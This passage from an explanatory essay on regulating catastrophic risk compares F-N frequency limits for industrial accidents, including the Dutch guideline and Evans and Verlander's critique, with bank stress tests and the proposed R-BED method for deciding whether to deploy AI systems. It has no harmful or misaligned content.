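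Companies can change these thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This makes some sense in terms of expected loss, because a second dangerous model adds less harm than the first. But if every company followed the same rule, the least careful one would set the standard for all. SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to publish any important change to their frameworks, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

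### Limits on how often large accidents may happen

The AI laws and company policies specify a size of harm but not how unlikely it must be. Regulators of chemical plants and other hazardous sites have set limits on F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The limit is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and a site passes if its own curve stays below the line at every N.

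The Netherlands formerly used the guideline

F = 0.001/N².

Accidents that kill at least ten people may then happen at most once in 100,000 years at any one site, and those that kill at least 100 at most once in 10 million years. The table compares this limit with one that starts at the same point but keeps expected deaths constant. Each row assumes that a site can have accidents of only one size.

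| Deaths per accident | Dutch guideline: at most once in | Expected deaths a year at the Dutch limit | Limit with constant expected deaths: at most once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 years | 0.0001 | 100,000 years |
| 100 | 10 million years | 0.00001 | 1 million years |
| 1,000 | 1 billion years | 0.000001 | 10 million years |

The Dutch guideline requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times rarer, whereas keeping the expected loss equal would require it to be only ten times rarer. In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj calculates the value this implies for preventing large accidents. If one death counts as 7 million Swiss francs, 100 separate deaths count as 700 million. A limit based on N², the square of the number of deaths, treats 100 deaths in one accident as if they cost 70 billion. For 1,000 deaths the figure is 7 trillion francs, which Høj compares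 with a yearly world output of less than 100 trillion. A large accident does have effects beyond the deaths, such as the closure of other plants, but Høj recommends estimating those directly.

### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that such limits can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Their proof needs only two sites and the limit F = 1/N. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, illustrate the proof with accident rates that are far too high for real plants. At one site, an accident kills ten people once every ten years, and at the other, an accident kills 100 people once a century. Both sites are exactly at the limit.

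If two sites each just meet the limit, the pair should just meet a limit twice as high. The table gives the yearly frequencies, with the limits in brackets.

| | Accidents killing 10 or more | Accidents killing 100 or more | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First site | 0.1 (0.1) | 0 (0.01) | 1 |
| Second site | 0.01 (0.1) | 0.01 (0.01) | 1 |
| Both together | 0.11 (0.2) | 0.01 (0.02) | 2 |

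The pair reaches 55% of its limit at one point and 50% at the other. If accidents at both sites became 80% more frequent, the pair would still pass, although each site would then fail if a regulator judged it separately. The decision therefore depends on where the regulator draws the boundary around a site. If the regulator kept the limit at 1/N for the pair, the pair would fail even though each site passes separately, and an owner could comply by dividing the business in two. Measuring expected deaths avoids this problem, because the total for the pair is always the sum for the two sites.

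The limit can also favour the more dangerous of two designs, because whether a site passes depends only on the point where it comes closest to the line. Høj compares two systems that just meet the limit F = 0.01/N. One has a single type of accident and causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. The other touches the line at every number of deaths from 1 to 1,000 and causes an average of 0.075, or 7.5 times as many. If the first system became slightly more dangerous, it would fail while the second still passed.

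The factor of 7.5 depends on the largest possible accident. It would be about 14 if accidents could kill up to a million people, and it grows without limit as that maximum rises. The mean of Pareto losses with a tail index α of 1 also grows without limit as the largest possible loss rises.

Evans and Verlander instead recommend minimising expected disutility, which is expected utility with the sign reversed. This method can still count 100 deaths in one incident as worse than 100 separate deaths. It would be consistent, but somebody would have to decide how much worse the single incident is.

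### Why regulators might keep the limits

Unlike the simple line, the steeper Dutch line also caps expected loss, because it corresponds to a tail index of 2, which keeps the average finite. Even a site that reached the line at every accident size from ten deaths upwards would cause, on average, only about one death every 5,000 years from such accidents, however large the largest of them were. This cap is useful where nobody knows how bad the worst accident could be.

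A limit can also protect people from a trade-off they wouldn't accept. Suppose a new process at a chemical plant would prevent one death a year from small accidents but add a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing 500 people in the town. The process would save a net average of half a life a year, but the residents might reasonably refuse it, particularly if most of the benefit went to people elsewhere.

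Regulators can reduce the inconsistency by using the limit only as a backstop. The consultancy Risktec describes a system with an upper level of risk that is unacceptable in almost all circumstances and a lower level below which operators need do nothing more. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the improvement. If a measure would save 0.01 lives a year, worth $70,000, and the regulator treats three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, the operator must buy it at any price up to $210,000 a year. This test gives operators a budget, whereas a limit alone requires them to spend whatever is necessary to get below it and gives them no reason to spend more.

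Such a limit is easier to check for accidents than for attacks. A site would need about 300,000 years without an accident to show, with 95% confidence, that its accident rate was below 1 in 100,000 a year, so engineers instead calculate the rate from records of how often valves, tanks and alarms fail. An attacker has no failure rate of this kind and may change the plan after seeing the defences.

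The method gives an absurdly low limit for an engineered pandemic. The Dutch formula would allow an epidemic that kills 100,000 people once every 10 trillion years. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study put the baseline chance at 0.3% a year, which is 30 billion times the limit. Even if the true risk were tiny, nobody could prove that it met the limit, because the chance of a mistake in the proof would be far larger than the limit.

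### Stress tests

A stress test avoids this difficulty because it needs no probability. Supervisors describe a "severe but plausible" scenario, such as a deep recession, and check whether a bank would survive it. Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital, must keep at least $4.5 billion, and would lose $9 billion in the scenario. It would end up with $3 billion, so it needs to raise another $1.5 billion in advance.

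British supervisors apply the same idea to cyberattacks and other disruptions. Banks must decide how long customers could tolerate losing each important service, and show that they could restore it within that time in severe but plausible scenarios. A bank can check much of this before an attack, for example by switching off its main data centre one weekend and trying to run payments from the backup.

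Financial regulators now worry about attacks that use AI. In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to finance ministers as chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators. Insurance Business reports that he called the effect of advanced AI on cyber risk the most immediate threat to the global financial system, partly because banks depend on a few cloud and technology companies. The article also cites a US Federal Reserve survey in which the share of respondents naming AI as a risk to financial stability rose from 30% to 50% in six months. The survey is limited evidence of concern about attacks, because it had only about 20 respondents and some were worried about share prices or borrowing.

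In October 2026, the finance ministers of the G7, a group of seven large economies, approved tabletop exercises in which people talk through how they would respond to AI attacks on banks (Sellers, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, 2026). Such an exercise could show that nobody knows who may suspend payments between two countries, or that several banks are counting on the same small team of outside specialists. It can't test whether the backups work, but it is cheap, and the agreements it produces would also help after an ordinary technical failure.

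### Reporting both kinds of loss

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a similar test for organisations deciding whether to put an AI system into use. The R-BED method separates expected loss from stressed loss, which is the loss in a stated severe scenario. Any system that could do serious or irreversible harm needs at least one such scenario, with its assumptions listed. Until the organisation has assessed whether it could withstand the scenario, it must treat the matter as unresolved, even if the expected loss is low.

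Together, the two figures would distinguish between risks that have the same expected loss. For the steady risk, the stressed loss is only slightly above the expected loss, while for the rare risk it is a hundred times as high. An owner with $50 billion could survive the steady risk's stressed loss but not the rare risk's.

Srivastava, an independent researcher, acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether R-BED improves decisions. Its results also depend on who chooses the scenario. A company could pick one that it knows it can survive, so R-BED requires some independent evidence wherever the possible harm is serious. Even a utility that chose honestly could justify very different budgets, because the most severe version of the scenario in the Lloyd's study of the power grid cost about four times as much as the mildest. An attacker may also choose a method that nobody rehearsed.

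A stress test can show what an organisation would need to survive a scenario, but not whether that protection is worth its price. One way to judge this is to calculate how likely the scenario would have to be to justify the spending. Suppose a payment network would take five days to recover from an attack, and supervisors require it to recover in two. A backup system that saves the three days costs $30 million a year, and those days would cost the network and its customers $3 billion. The backup is worth buying if the chance of such an attack is at least 1% a year. Supervisors who set the two-day limit are in effect assuming that the chance is at least that high, or that the $3 billion leaves out some of the harm. If they published the 1% figure with the requirement, banks and outside experts could challenge it.
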